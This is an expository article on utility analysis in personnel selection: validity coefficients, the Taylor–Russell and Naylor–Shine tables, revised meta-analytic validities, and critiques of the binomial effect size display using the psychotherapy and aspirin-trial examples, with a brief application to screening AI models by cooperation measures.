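# Utility analysis for tests of modest validity, from hiring to AI cooperation measures

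## What a validity coefficient says about a selection decision

Utility analysis is a set of methods for working out what a test is worth to someone choosing among candidates. Industrial psychologists developed most of these methods between the late 1930s and the 1950s to help employers decide whom to hire. The methods start from the correlation between test scores and some later outcome, and use it to estimate how many more of the new hires will do well and what that is worth to the employer after the cost of testing.

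Validity coefficients are usually small. Suppose an employer has more applicants than jobs and can buy a test whose scores correlate 0.3 with later job performance. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation, so 0.3 is much closer to no relation than to a perfect one. The test may still be worth using, depending on facts that the correlation leaves out, such as how many people apply for each job and how many of them would do well if hired.

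### Ten candidates for three jobs

Suppose ten candidates apply for three vacancies. To keep the arithmetic simple, we rank them on the test and again on their later performance, from 10 for the best to 1 for the worst. Unlike in real hiring, all ten start work, so we know how each one performs.

| Candidate | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test score | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
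| Later performance | 7 | 3 | 9 | 4 | 10 | 6 | 1 | 8 | 5 | 2 |

The test score is the *predictor*, which is available at the time of the decision. Performance is the *criterion*, the later outcome the decision-maker cares about. The *validity coefficient*, r, is the correlation between the two across candidates, which is 0.30 for these ten. With three jobs for ten people, the *selection ratio*, the share of candidates chosen, is 0.3. Suppose a performance of 6 or better counts as success. A, C, E, F and H reach 6, so the *base rate*, the share of candidates who would succeed if chosen without the test, is 0.5. If the employer hires the three top scorers, A, B and C, two of them succeed, so the *success ratio*, the share of chosen candidates who succeed, is two thirds. Choosing at random would have given one half on average.

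The test also made many ranking errors. B ranked second on the test but eighth in job performance. E, the best performer, scored below the cutoff, as did H, who had the third-lowest score but was the third-best performer. The ten candidates form 45 pairs, and the higher scorer performed better in 27 of them, or 60%.

In a large pool with r = 0.3, if both scores follow a bell curve, a plot of performance against test score is a nearly round cloud with a slight upward tilt. A candidate who scores one standard deviation above the mean on the test, ahead of 84% of the pool, will on average perform 0.3 standard deviations above the mean. Performance among candidates with that test score has a standard deviation of √(1 − r²), or 0.95, almost as large as the whole pool's. Such a candidate therefore has a 62% chance of performing better than the average candidate, and one who scores a standard deviation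 below the mean still has a 38% chance.

### Two readings that make the test look useless

The most familiar way to judge a correlation is to square it. The result, r², is the share of the criterion's variance (its squared standard deviation) that the predictor accounts for. For r = 0.3, the test score accounts for 9% of the variance in performance and leaves the other 91% unexplained.

An older measure, the index of forecasting efficiency, makes a modest correlation look even weaker. Without the test, the best guess of every candidate's performance is the mean, and the typical error is one standard deviation. With the test, the best guess moves up or down with the score, and the typical error shrinks to √(1 − r²) standard deviations. The index is the proportional reduction in error, 1 − √(1 − r²). It is about 4.6% at r = 0.3 and 13% at r = 0.5. To halve the error, r has to reach 0.87, which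 no ordinary hiring method comes near.

Psychologists already disagreed about such thresholds a century ago. Bingham and Freyd (1926), in *Procedures in Employment Psychology*, reported that some authorities insisted on a correlation of 0.60, while others thought 0.23 showed an important relationship. They also reproduced a grading scheme in which 0.3 counted as "present but low". They thought that coefficients cannot be graded in general and that each has to be interpreted case by case.

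Both yardsticks measure how far off a forecast for one person is likely to be. If B wants to know how B will do, the 4.6% is the relevant figure, and H has a fair complaint about being turned away. But an employer with a batch of vacancies needs the people it chooses to be better, on average, than the people it would have chosen otherwise, and it can achieve this without an accurate forecast for anyone. About half of its hires will do worse than their scores suggest and about half will do better, so over many hires those errors largely cancel. The average advantage of higher scorers, which appears as the tilt of the cloud, remains.

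In the large pool, the top 30% of scorers average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean on the test, a figure known as the selection intensity. Multiplying this by r = 0.3 gives their expected performance, 0.35 standard deviations above the mean. The average for any hundred such hires will differ from that figure by about 0.1 through chance, so the gain will still be clearly visible. With a perfect test the gain would be the full 1.16, so a test with r = 0.3 achieves 30% of the maximum. Roach (1984), in *Decision-Theoretic Approach to Personnel Selection*, recounts that the psychologist Hubert Brogden showed in 1946 that the validity coefficient generally equals the proportion of the maximum gain a test achieves. The right measure of a test's value for selection is therefore r, and squaring it makes a modest test look negligible.

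The maximum depends on the situation. Schmidt and Hunter (1998) describe the extremes in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*. A test has no value if a firm must hire everyone who applies or if all applicants would perform equally well. A firm that could hire only the top 1% would gain enormously per hire, but few firms can reject 99 of every 100 applicants, and selection ratios typically fall between 0.30 and 0.70.

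### The validities that hiring methods reach

The same review by Schmidt and Hunter was long the standard source of validities. It summarized 85 years of research on 19 hiring methods. The validities ranged from 0.54 for work sample tests, in which applicants do a piece of the job, and 0.51 for tests of general cognitive ability, down to 0.02 for handwriting analysis and −0.01 for the applicant's age. These figures are now out of date. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) compares them with estimates from a re-analysis that the same team published in 2022, and most of the new values are lower, some by a lot.

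| Hiring method | 1998 estimate | Revised estimate | Revised, low end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview (planned, job-related questions) | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Biographical questionnaire, scored from data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Work sample test | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
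| Assessment centre (simulated tasks before assessors) | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Years of experience | 0.18 | 0.07 | −0.07 |

Of the 25 entries in the full revised list, sixteen have validities between 0.2 and 0.4 and only the structured interview has a higher one, so the employer's test, with r = 0.3, is fairly good by the standards of personnel selection.

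The last column matters as much as the one before it because validity differs from one workplace to the next. It gives the low end, the value that a method's validity should exceed in nine settings out of ten. For structured interviews, validity in the middle 80% of settings ranges from 0.18 to 0.66. Sackett and colleagues suggest reading the headline figure as 0.42 plus or minus 0.24, and note that a cautious employer might prefer the biographical questionnaire, which has a slightly lower mean but a higher low-end value. Some of the spread reflects quality of design, since two firms may use very different interviews that they both call structured.

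Employers can also combine methods. A weighted composite of six common predictors has a validity of 0.61 under the revised estimates, compared with 0.66 under the old ones. The lower estimates for individual predictors therefore affect a firm that relies on one test much more than a firm that uses several.

### Observed and corrected coefficients

Researchers have adjusted every estimate in the table upwards. A validation study starts with an observed coefficient, usually calculated from current employees' scores and their supervisors' ratings. Using current employees and relying on supervisors' ratings both tend to lower the coefficient.

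Supervisor ratings lower a test's observed validity because supervisors disagree, and no test can predict the quirks of a single rater. The correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same workers, called the interrater reliability, is about 0.61 for ordinary jobs and 0.46 for managerial ones. The usual correction is to divide the observed validity by the square root of this reliability. The result depends heavily on which reliability is used. When Sackett and colleagues replaced a general value of 0.60 with the managerial 0.46, the estimate for assessment centres rose from 0.29 to 0.33 without any new evidence about assessment centres. The correction suits a hiring decision because the employer cares about performance, not one supervisor's opinion of it. A similar correction for noise in the test scores would not be suitable, because the employer has to decide using the noisy scores.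 Neither the 1998 estimates nor the revised ones include that second correction.

The other problem, range restriction, arises because low scorers may never have been hired. Suppose r is 0.3 among applicants and the firm hires the top 30% on the test alone. Scores vary less among those hired, so the correlation in that group drops to about 0.16. Statisticians can correct for this if they know u, the standard deviation of scores among employees divided by the standard deviation among applicants, but most studies do not report it.

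Almost all of the dispute about the revised figures concerns what to do when a study doesn't report u. Earlier meta-analyses took an average u from the few studies that gave one and applied it to all the rest. According to Sackett and colleagues, those few were mostly studies of applicants, where the restriction can be severe. About 80% of validation studies instead test current employees, whom the firm hired by other means and whose scores therefore cover nearly the full range. Applying the large correction to them inflates the result. John Hunter's 1983 analysis of a US government aptitude battery, on which the old figure for cognitive ability rests, used a u of 0.67. In the simplest standard formula, that value raises a correlation of 0.30 to 0.42. *A reply to commentaries on “Revisiting the design of selection systems”* (Sackett, Berry and colleagues, 2023) gives a u of 0.86, from a reworking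 of the reports behind Hunter's analysis, which would raise the same correlation only to 0.34.

Critics dispute this. Deniz Ones and Chockalingam Viswesvaran argued that studies of applicants and studies of employees find similar observed validities for cognitive tests, so the restriction must be similar in both. Others objected that making no correction amounts to a correction of zero, which is also a guess. In their reply, Sackett and colleagues cite a 1984 meta-analysis that separated the designs more finely. Observed validity was 0.34 among current employees, 0.30 among people tested before hiring whose scores the firm ignored, and 0.26 where the firm had used the scores to hire. That ordering fits their account, though the differences are modest. They grant that an uncorrected figure will often be a little low, but prefer that error to overstating validity. Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues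 (2025), including Ones and Viswesvaran, continued the argument by defending the tests in *In defence of cognitive ability testing*.

Newer data on cognitive ability make this dispute less important. The meta-analysis *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability and Job Performance* (2023) covers 153 samples from this century, with 40,740 people, and finds a mean observed validity of 0.16 and a corrected one of 0.22. Even the critics' assumptions do not bring the estimate back to 0.51. Assuming a reliability of 0.60 and applying Hunter's u of 0.67 to every sample raises 0.16 only to about 0.30. Jobs may have changed as well as methods. The older studies drew heavily on manufacturing, and Sackett and colleagues pass on the suggestion that teamwork and other less cognitively demanding parts of work now count for more in supervisors' judgments of performance.

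An employer who puts 0.51 into a utility calculation instead of 0.22 will expect 2.3 times the gain from the same test on the same applicants, because the gain is proportional to r. Using the raw 0.16 instead of 0.22 lowers the expected gain by about a quarter. A reader therefore needs to know which coefficient was used before judging any estimate of what a test is worth.

### The same arithmetic for AI models

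According to Roach's summary, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Goldine Gleser argued in 1957 that a test has value only for a particular kind of decision with particular costs and outcomes. Two decisions about AI systems have the same parts as the hiring problem, with AI models as the candidates. The predictor is a cooperation measure, which scores how far a model acts for joint benefit, usually based on its play in economic games where each player weighs its own payoff against the group's. The criterion is the model's conduct in deployment, when it does real work.

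An organisation may need to pick one model from a shortlist. With five models on the list, the selection ratio is 0.2, which favours testing, but the organisation makes only one "hire", so a bad pick cannot average out over many choices. It may instead need to decide whether to admit each of a number of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Most of the agents may be harmless, so the relevant figure is the failure rate, the share that would fail if admitted without the test. The organisation then has to weigh each failure it keeps out against the sound agents it wrongly rejects.

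## The Taylor–Russell tables of 1939

In 1939 the psychologists H. C. Taylor and J. T. Russell published tables that an employer can use to predict the success ratio, which is the share of new hires who will succeed if it chooses them by a test. To look up the ratio, the employer needs the test's validity coefficient, the selection ratio and the base rate. The gain from testing is the success ratio minus the base rate.

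Taylor and Russell held that a test's value depends on the decision it serves, and they showed that a test of low validity can bring considerable benefit. Curtis (1967), in *The Application of Decision Theory and Scaling Methods to Selection Test Evaluation*, calls this the first major step towards judging tests by the decisions they improve. Other psychologists were slow to follow. Curtis reviewed 32 validity reports that the journal *Personnel Psychology* printed in 1959, and none gave any numerical measure of a test's value except the validity coefficient.

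### From two bell curves to a success ratio

The model assumes that the predictor and the criterion both follow bell curves, and that plotting one against the other gives a tilted oval cloud of points. Let X be a candidate's predictor score and Y the candidate's later performance, both measured in standard deviations from the mean of all candidates.

The firm hires everyone whose score is above a cutoff, x_c. The selection ratio determines where this cutoff lies. If the firm hires 20% of candidates, x_c is 0.84, because 20% of a bell curve lies more than 0.84 standard deviations above the mean. The base rate determines a second cutoff, y_c, the lowest performance that counts as success. If half of all candidates would succeed, y_c is 0. On the plot, x_c is a vertical line and y_c a horizontal one, and together they divide the cloud into four regions. The success ratio is

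P(X ≥ x_c and Y ≥ y_c) ÷ P(X ≥ x_c).

The denominator is the part of the cloud to the right of the vertical line, which is just the selection ratio. The numerator is the part of that region that also lies above the horizontal line. The success ratio is therefore a ratio of two areas, each weighted by how densely candidates fill it. To find the numerator, one integrates the joint density of X and Y,

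exp[−(x² − 2rxy + y²) ÷ 2(1 − r²)] ÷ 2π√(1 − r²),

over all x above x_c and all y above y_c. This integral has no simple general solution, so before computers people needed printed tables.

The success ratio is easier to picture one candidate at a time. Performance at score x averages rx, with the standard deviation of √(1 − r²) given earlier, so a candidate's chance of success is the share of a standard normal curve that lies below (rx − y_c) ÷ √(1 − r²). The success ratio is the average of this chance over everyone the firm hires.

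Gempp (2026) wrote a free software package for these calculations, and one of its guides, *Taylor-Russell and the Thomas-Owen-Gunst multivariate extension*, works through a case with a base rate of 0.50, a selection ratio of 0.20 and r = 0.35. For 1,000 candidates, the four regions hold these numbers:

| | Would succeed | Would fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen | 139 | 61 | 200 |
| Rejected | 361 | 439 | 800 |
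| Total | 500 | 500 | 1,000 |

The success ratio is 139 ÷ 200, or 0.70, a gain of 20 percentage points over choosing at random. A candidate who scores exactly at the cutoff has a 62% chance of succeeding, and one two standard deviations above the mean has a 77% chance.

In the bottom row, the firm rejects 361 people who would have done well, mostly because it has too few jobs. Even a perfect test, which would fill all 200 places with people who succeed, would turn away 300 such people. The test's errors account for the other 61, one for each person hired who fails.

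### How the gain depends on the pool

The next table applies the formula to the range of validities that most hiring methods reach. Each entry is a success ratio in percent.

| Base rate | r | Top 10% chosen | Top 20% chosen | Top 50% chosen | Top 90% chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.2 | 31 | 28 | 24 | 21 |
| 20% | 0.3 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 21 |
| 20% | 0.4 | 44 | 38 | 29 | 22 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 64 | 61 | 56 | 52 |
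| 50% | 0.3 | 71 | 67 | 60 | 52 |
| 50% | 0.4 | 77 | 72 | 63 | 53 |
| 80% | 0.2 | 89 | 87 | 84 | 81 |
| 80% | 0.3 | 92 | 90 | 87 | 82 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 95 | 93 | 89 | 83 |

Three of these entries are one point lower than in Curtis's reprint of the 1939 tables, a difference too small to affect any decision.

With a base rate of 50%, a firm that hires half its applicants using a test with r = 0.4 gets a success ratio of 63%. A firm that hires one applicant in ten gets 64% using a test with r = 0.2. Attracting more applicants can thus raise the success ratio as much as doubling the test's validity, provided that the extra applicants are as good as the others.

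In the right-hand column, where the firm hires 90% of applicants, the test hardly matters because it can only help by removing the other 10%. The base rate is the average of the success rates among those hired and those rejected, weighted by the size of each group. Even if everyone rejected would have failed, the success ratio would therefore rise only from 50% to 50 ÷ 0.9, or 56%. A test with r = 0.3 raises it by about two of those six points.

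A high base rate also limits the gain. If 80% of candidates would succeed anyway, no test can add more than 20 percentage points to the success ratio, and if 95% would succeed, no test can add more than five. A very low base rate limits the gain too, unless the firm is very selective. If only 5% of candidates would succeed and the firm hires half of them, a perfect test would put all the successes in the hired half, but the success ratio would still be only 10%. The success ratio cannot exceed the base rate divided by the selection ratio, or 100% if that is lower.

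Curtis shows the same pattern for a firm that hires half its applicants using a test with r = 0.50. The gain is 17 points at a base rate of 50%, but only about four points at a base rate of 5% or 95%. Curtis also shows that a test with r = 0.90 gains ten points at a base rate of 10% or 90%, the same gain as a test with r = 0.30 at a base rate of 50%.

That comparison depends on counting in percentage points. In the table above, a firm that hires the top 10% with r = 0.3 gains 21 points at a base rate of 50% and 12 at a base rate of 80%. But the share of hires who fail drops from 50% to 29% in the weaker pool and from 20% to 8% in the stronger one, which is a larger proportional cut. Which matters more depends on what a failure costs, and the tables don't include costs.

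The tables as reprinted in O'Reilly's *The Taylor-Russell Tables* define the base rate as the proportion of present employees considered satisfactory. Those employees are not a random sample of applicants, because the firm chose them by interviews, references or other methods. If a firm enters their success rate, the gain it reads off is a gain over its existing methods. That is usually the comparison it wants, but the figure holds only if the firm keeps those methods and adds the test to them. The validity coefficient should then be the test's validity among people who have already passed the other checks, which is often lower than its validity among all applicants.

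### Working backwards from a target

Any three of the four quantities determine the fourth. Waller (2023), in *A Taylor-Russell Function for Multiple Predictors*, documents a program that solves for whichever one the user leaves out. An employer can therefore choose a target success ratio and calculate how valid the test, or how selective the hiring, must be to reach it.

Suppose the base rate is 50%, and a firm hires 20% of applicants and wants 70% of its hires to succeed. Gempp's guide puts the required validity at 0.356. A target of 80% would require about 0.53. No single method in the revised list of validities reaches that, but the composite of six predictors does.

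Usually the employer already has a test and can change only the cutoff. For 70% of its hires to succeed, the firm can take the top 19% of applicants if r = 0.35, but only about the top 12% if r = 0.3. To fill ten posts it would need about 52 applicants in the first case and 86 in the second, so a small shortfall in validity can make recruitment expensive. In a harder example from Waller's manual, 30% of candidates would succeed and r is 0.3, so a firm that wants half its hires to succeed can take only the top 10%.

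Ambitious targets quickly become impractical. Owen and Li (1979), in *The Use of Cutting Scores in Selection Procedures*, tabulated the share of candidates an institution can accept if it wants 95% of them to succeed. The figures for three validities are:

| Base rate | r = 0.3 | r = 0.4 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.35% | 4.3% | 14.3% |
| 80% | 1.8% | 10.7% | 25.2% |
| 85% | 8.8% | 25.6% | 43.2% |
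| 90% | 36.5% | 56.7% | 70.5% |

A college where 75% of students graduate could not realistically raise that rate to 95% using a test with a validity of r = 0.3, because it would have to accept fewer than four in every thousand applicants. If 90% already graduate, the college could use the same test to reach 95% while accepting more than a third of applicants.

A high target also excludes many people who would have succeeded. Owen and Li give an example with r = 0.90, far above what admission tests achieve. A college raises its graduation rate from 75% to 95% by accepting 69% of applicants, but 31% of those it rejects would have graduated. Owen and Li were impatient with writers on student selection who avoided the point that any cutoff short of accepting everyone will turn away some people who could have succeeded.

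### Performance as a matter of degree

The tables treat success as all or nothing, so a hire who barely meets the employer's standard counts the same as the best performer in the firm. The result therefore depends on where the employer sets that standard, even when the people hired and their performance are the same. In the worked case, with r = 0.35 and the top 20% chosen, the gain is 20 percentage points if half of all candidates would meet the standard. It falls to 12 points with a lower standard that 80% would meet, and to about 16 with a higher one that only 20% would meet.

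J. C. Naylor and L. C. Shine removed this dependence in 1965 by leaving performance on its continuous scale, so their table does not use a base rate. It gives the average performance of the chosen candidates, which is r times the selection intensity, as in the earlier calculation for the top 30% of scorers.

For a bell curve, the selection intensity is the height of the curve at the cutoff divided by the selection ratio. At a selection ratio of 0.20, the height is 0.280, so the selection intensity is 1.40. A second guide to Gempp's package, *Continuous and monetary utility*, multiplies this by r = 0.35 and gets a gain of 0.49 standard deviations. In *SELECT3*, Mullen (1985) described a 98-line program for a small home computer that reproduced the Naylor–Shine table, generally to within 0.005.

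The continuous version suits jobs in which better work is always worth more, and converting its results to money requires only a value for one standard deviation of performance. It is less suitable when the outcome has two values, such as passing or failing a course, or being kept or dismissed after probation. Curtis argued that in such cases a correlation gives too much weight to differences that change nothing. If a navy school graduates everyone above a certain mark, it matters a great deal whether a student finishes just above or just below it, and much less how far above. According to Owen and Li, Cronbach and Gleser similarly preferred the Taylor–Russell tables in 1957 when all successful employees contribute about equally, and otherwise regarded them as a rough approximation to the continuous result.

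### Several tests at once

The 1939 tables cover one predictor. Employers that use several tests can still apply the tables by combining the scores into a weighted composite and treating it as a single test. But many set a separate minimum on each test, so that a high score on one cannot make up for a low score on another. The share of candidates who pass every test then depends on each cutoff and on how strongly the tests correlate.

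Thomas, Owen and Gunst (1977), in *Improving the Use of Educational Tests as Selection Tools*, published tables of the Taylor–Russell type for two cutoffs. The success ratio is still the share of accepted candidates who succeed, but candidates must now pass both tests to be accepted. In their main example, the base rate is 60%, each test has a validity of 0.70, and the two tests correlate 0.50. To accept 20% of candidates, a college sets each cutoff so that about 35% pass that test, and 97% of those it accepts will succeed. If it accepts half, about 65% pass each test and the success ratio falls to 87%.

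Few pairs of tests are that good. Gempp's guide also has an example with validities of 0.40 and 0.35, a correlation of 0.30 between the tests and a base rate of 50%. If the firm requires a score in the top half on both tests, 30% of candidates qualify and 70.5% of them succeed. With the better test alone, 68.9% would succeed at the same selection ratio, so the second test adds less than two points. An optimally weighted composite of the two would have a validity of 0.47 and a success rate of 72.3%. When the firm has both scores for everyone and the model's assumptions hold, such a composite does at least as well as separate cutoffs because it ranks candidates by their chance of success. Separate cutoffs can still make sense if the second test is expensive and the firm gives it only to those who pass the first, or if the job has a minimum requirement that other strengths can't make up for.

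For decades it was mathematically difficult to use more than two tests, because each additional test adds a dimension to the integral. Computers can now evaluate these integrals numerically. Niels Waller's manual describes its program as the first generalisation of the model to three or more tests, and Ziyu Ren and Waller set out the extended model in a 2024 journal article.

### When the cloud is not an oval

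Every figure so far assumes that scores and performance follow bell curves and that average performance rises in a straight line with the test score. Real data can depart from these assumptions without the correlation showing it. Allred (1991), in *Alternatives to the Validity Coefficient for Reporting the Test-Criterion Relationship*, constructed two data sets of 1,000 people, each with a validity of 0.65. In one, everybody with a high score performed well, while people with low scores performed at every level. This can happen when a test measures prior experience, because some low scorers gain that experience on the job. In the other, low scorers all performed badly, while high scorers' performance varied widely.

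With the same cutoff on each test, the first data set had almost no failures among those accepted, but many of those rejected would have succeeded. The second had many failures among those accepted, but none of those rejected would have succeeded. An employer for whom failures are costly would want the first test and should be wary of the second. The Taylor–Russell formula cannot distinguish the two tests because r is the same for both.

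Allred's remedy is to replace the formula with an expectancy table, which divides the test scores into bands and shows what share of people in each band succeeded. In another of Allred's data sets, the test has a validity of only 0.19, and 67% of people in the highest band succeeded, compared with 41% in the lowest. A manager can read the table without knowing any statistics, and it does not depend on the shape of the scatterplot. But it requires performance data for people across the whole range of scores, and a firm that has been selecting on the test will not have data for low scorers. It also requires many people in each band, whereas the formula uses the whole sample to estimate a single number.

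Owen and Li also suggested transforming the scores until each variable looks normal, and then applying the model. They thought this would probably make the joint distribution normal too, though it does not have to. But Frederic Lord and Melvin Novick, whose 1968 textbook Owen and Li quoted, considered the assumption of normality wrong for most uses of tests, and recommended the tables "to afford perspective, primarily, rather than to supply precise values".

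### Few hires and uncertain inputs

A success ratio of 70% is an average over many hires. If each hire has a 70% chance of success independently of the others, the number of successes in a group follows the binomial distribution. In the worked case, a firm that hires 20 people should expect 14 successes, but about one time in twenty it will see ten or fewer, which is no better than the average result without a test. A firm that hires five people will see two or fewer succeed about one time in six, compared with half the time without the test. The test is clearly helping, but a manager who hires five people a year may need several years to notice.

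The continuous version has the same problem. *Using order statistics to assess the sampling variability of personnel selection utility* shows how to calculate the spread of average performance when a firm hires a limited number of people. In the worked case, the expected gain is 0.49 standard deviations, with a standard error of about 0.21 for a group of 20 hires. The actual gain would therefore fall between roughly 0.1 and 0.9 standard deviations in 95% of such groups.

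These ranges assume that the firm knows r and the base rate exactly. It normally has only estimates, often from a small study. Owen and Li replace each estimate with a cautious lower limit. They start from a sample of people who were not selected on the test, and calculate a value that the true correlation will exceed with 95% confidence. They do the same for the base rate. In their example, a sample of 17 people has a correlation of 0.94 and implies a base rate of about 98%. The lower limits are 0.86 and 90%.

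The adjustment is much larger for tests of ordinary validity. Suppose a firm tests 100 people and finds r = 0.3, with a lower limit of about 0.14. If the base rate is 50% and the firm chooses the top 20%, the expected success ratio is 67% if the estimate is right, but 58% at the lower limit. If the firm had tested fewer than about 30 people, the lower limit would be below zero. The test might then have no validity, and the firm would stop under Owen and Li's procedure.

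## Psychotherapy and aspirin trials shown as success rates

The Taylor–Russell tables require a base rate and a selection ratio as well as r, but a researcher reporting the effect of a treatment often has only r. Researchers usually square it, which makes most treatments look weak. In *A Simple, General Purpose Display of Magnitude of Experimental Effect* (1982), the psychologist Robert Rosenthal and the statistician Donald Rubin proposed the binomial effect size display (BESD), which converts r alone into a pair of success rates.

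In 1977 Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass combined the results of several hundred studies of whether psychotherapy works and found an average effect equivalent to r = 0.32. Squaring this gives 10% of the variance in outcomes, and at least one critic, Bernard Rimland, thought so low a figure discredited psychotherapy. Rosenthal and Rubin showed the same correlation as a rise in the success rate from 34% to 66%. They pointed out that if the outcome were death, this would cut the death rate from 66% to 34%, and few people would call that a small effect.

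To make the display, take 0.50 + r/2 as the success rate with treatment and 0.50 − r/2 as the rate without it. The difference between the two rates is then r itself. For psychotherapy the full table is:

| | Improved | Did not improve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychotherapy | 66 | 34 | 100 |
| No psychotherapy | 34 | 66 | 100 |
| Total | 100 | 100 | 200 |

These 200 people are hypothetical. The display sets both the share who had therapy and the share who improved at half, whatever those shares were in the actual studies.

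### Where the rule comes from

The rule is exact when r comes from a two-by-two table whose margins (the row and column totals) are all 50%. R. F. Strahan gave the derivation in 1991, and Randolph and Edmondson (2005) reprint it in *Using the Binomial Effect Size Display (BESD)*.

Let a and b be the numbers of treated people who succeed and fail, and c and d the same numbers for untreated people. If treatment and success each count as 1 and their absence as 0, the ordinary correlation between them is the phi coefficient:

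φ = (ad − bc) ÷ √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)].

If all four margins are 100, then d equals a, and b and c both equal 100 − a. The denominator is 10,000 and the numerator is a² − (100 − a)², or 200a − 10,000. Dividing gives r = a/50 − 1, so a = 50 + 50r. With r = 0.32, a is 66.

Neither of the display's two famous cases meets these conditions. The aspirin trial has a two-by-two table, but its margins are far from 50%. The psychotherapy average comes mostly from scores on continuous scales, so it has no original two-by-two table.

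### The aspirin trial

In December 1987 the organisers of the Physicians' Health Study decided to stop the aspirin part of their trial early. They had randomly assigned 22,071 American doctors to take aspirin or a placebo every other day. Aspirin was so clearly preventing heart attacks that they thought it unethical to keep withholding it from the placebo group. By then 104 of the 11,037 doctors on aspirin had had a heart attack, compared with 189 of the 11,034 on placebo.

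The correlation between taking aspirin and avoiding a heart attack was 0.034. Its square is 0.0011, which means aspirin accounted for about a tenth of one percent of the variance. Rosenthal featured the trial in a 1990 article because a result with such a small r² was enough to end the trial, which makes it hard to believe that r² measures importance.

As an argument against squaring, the example works well. As a picture of what aspirin did, the display works badly:

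| | Actual heart-attack rate | Rate in the display |
|---|---|---|
| Aspirin | 0.94% | 48.3% |
| Placebo | 1.71% | 51.7% |
| Difference | 0.77 points | 3.4 points |
| Proportional reduction | 45% | 7% |

Only 1.3% of the doctors had a heart attack, but the display replaces that rate with 50%. This makes the difference in percentage points more than four times too large. It also shrinks the proportional reduction, which led the organisers to stop the trial, from 45% to 7%.

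The size of the first distortion follows from the formula for phi. Let q be the share of people who receive the treatment and m the share who have the outcome, in both groups together. The actual difference between the groups is

r × √[m(1 − m)] ÷ √[q(1 − q)].

When the groups are the same size, the difference is 2r√[m(1 − m)], where m is the share of all the people who have the outcome. This equals r if half have it, 0.8r if 20% do, and 0.6r if 10% do. At the trial's 1.3%, it is 0.23r, so the 3.4 points correspond to an actual difference of 0.77 points.

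A rare outcome also limits how large r can be. If aspirin had prevented every heart attack in its group, making the counts 0 and 189, the correlation would still have been only 0.093. The display would show heart attacks in 45.4% of the aspirin group and 54.6% of the placebo group.

It is easy to slip between the real and the imaginary tables. Funder and Ozer (2019), in *Evaluating Effect Size in Psychological Research*, recommend the display as a way to work out concrete consequences such as lives saved, and go on to say that the aspirin correlation implied 85 fewer heart attacks. That number is correct, but it comes from the raw counts, as 189 minus 104. Applied to a group of 11,000, the display would have implied about 370. (Funder and Ozer also describe the participants as people who had already had a heart attack, whereas the trial was about preventing a first one.)

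Any success rate also depends on what counts as success. The trial's final analysis, after an average of five years, showed a 44% reduction in heart attacks but no reduction in total cardiovascular deaths. A display based on those deaths would have shown almost no effect.

### The case against the display

K. O. McGraw objected in 1991 that the display replaces the original data with an artificial case that has the same correlation, distorting the data so badly that it misleads. Readers who see "34%" and "66%" will naturally take them for actual patient outcomes. Strahan, more mildly, complained that the display is one of the "what if?" techniques of statistics, which describe how results would look under conditions that did not hold and are only as useful as the reader's understanding of those conditions.

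Thompson and Schumacker (1997), in *An Evaluation of Rosenthal and Rubin's Binomial Effect Size Display*, concluded that the display suits only two-by-two tables in which phi is the measure of effect, and that it dramatically distorts effects when success rates differ from 50%. They also found that it adds little to the raw percentages. Anyone who can calculate phi from a two-by-two table already has the actual rates. For the aspirin trial, "0.94% against 1.71%" is as short as the display and, unlike the display, gives the true rates.

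Many studies measure outcomes as scores, so they have no raw percentages to report. L. M. Hsu argued in 2004 that the binomial effect size display overstates the difference in success rates for continuous variables as well as for those with only two values.

In the psychotherapy example, r = 0.32 means that, with groups of equal size, the treated group's average is 0.68 standard deviations above the untreated group's. Suppose the scores in each group follow a bell curve and success means scoring above the point halfway between the two averages. Then about 63% of treated people and 37% of untreated people succeed. The difference is 26 points rather than the 32 the display shows, even in the case most favourable to the display, where half of all the people are treated and half succeed. With a stricter standard that only 10% of untreated people meet, 27% of treated people meet it, and the difference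 falls to 17 points.

So the 34% and 66% success rates are too far apart even on the display's own assumptions. Therapy still looks effective, and Rosenthal and Rubin were right that "only 10% of the variance" understates its benefit, but rates of 37% and 63% would have supported their point almost as well.

### The reply that it standardises

Rosenthal answered his early critics in 1991 by describing the display as a standard format for showing a correlation, appropriate exactly when the correlation is. He conceded that when an outcome is very lopsided, the ratio of the two risks or the raw difference between them is a better measure. Randolph and Edmondson similarly say that readers should treat the figures as "standardized" percentages from an artificial situation with a 50% base rate. On this view, the display isn't meant to estimate real rates, so it shouldn't be criticized for getting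 them wrong.

He also argued that differences in percentages are fairly stable when r stays the same and the margins change, whereas ratios are not. The formula above supports this for larger correlations. With r = 0.32 and two equal groups, the success rates are 34% and 66% if half of all the people succeed, and 0.4% and 19.6% if only 10% do. The difference falls from 32 points to 19, while the ratio rises from about 2 to 49. The argument is less convincing for aspirin. The drop from 3.4 points to 0.77 is small on a scale of 100, but it means 85 fewer heart attacks instead of 370.

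Standardising is a legitimate way to make results comparable. Demographers publish age-standardised death rates, which describe no actual population, to compare countries with different age structures. But standardising requires a choice about what to hold constant when the margins change. The display holds r constant, while medical researchers would more often hold constant the odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in the other. In the aspirin trial it was 0.55. A table with 50% margins and that odds ratio would show heart-attack rates of 42.5% and 57.5%. The difference of 15 points is more than four times the difference in the display, although both tables present the aspirin result with even margins.

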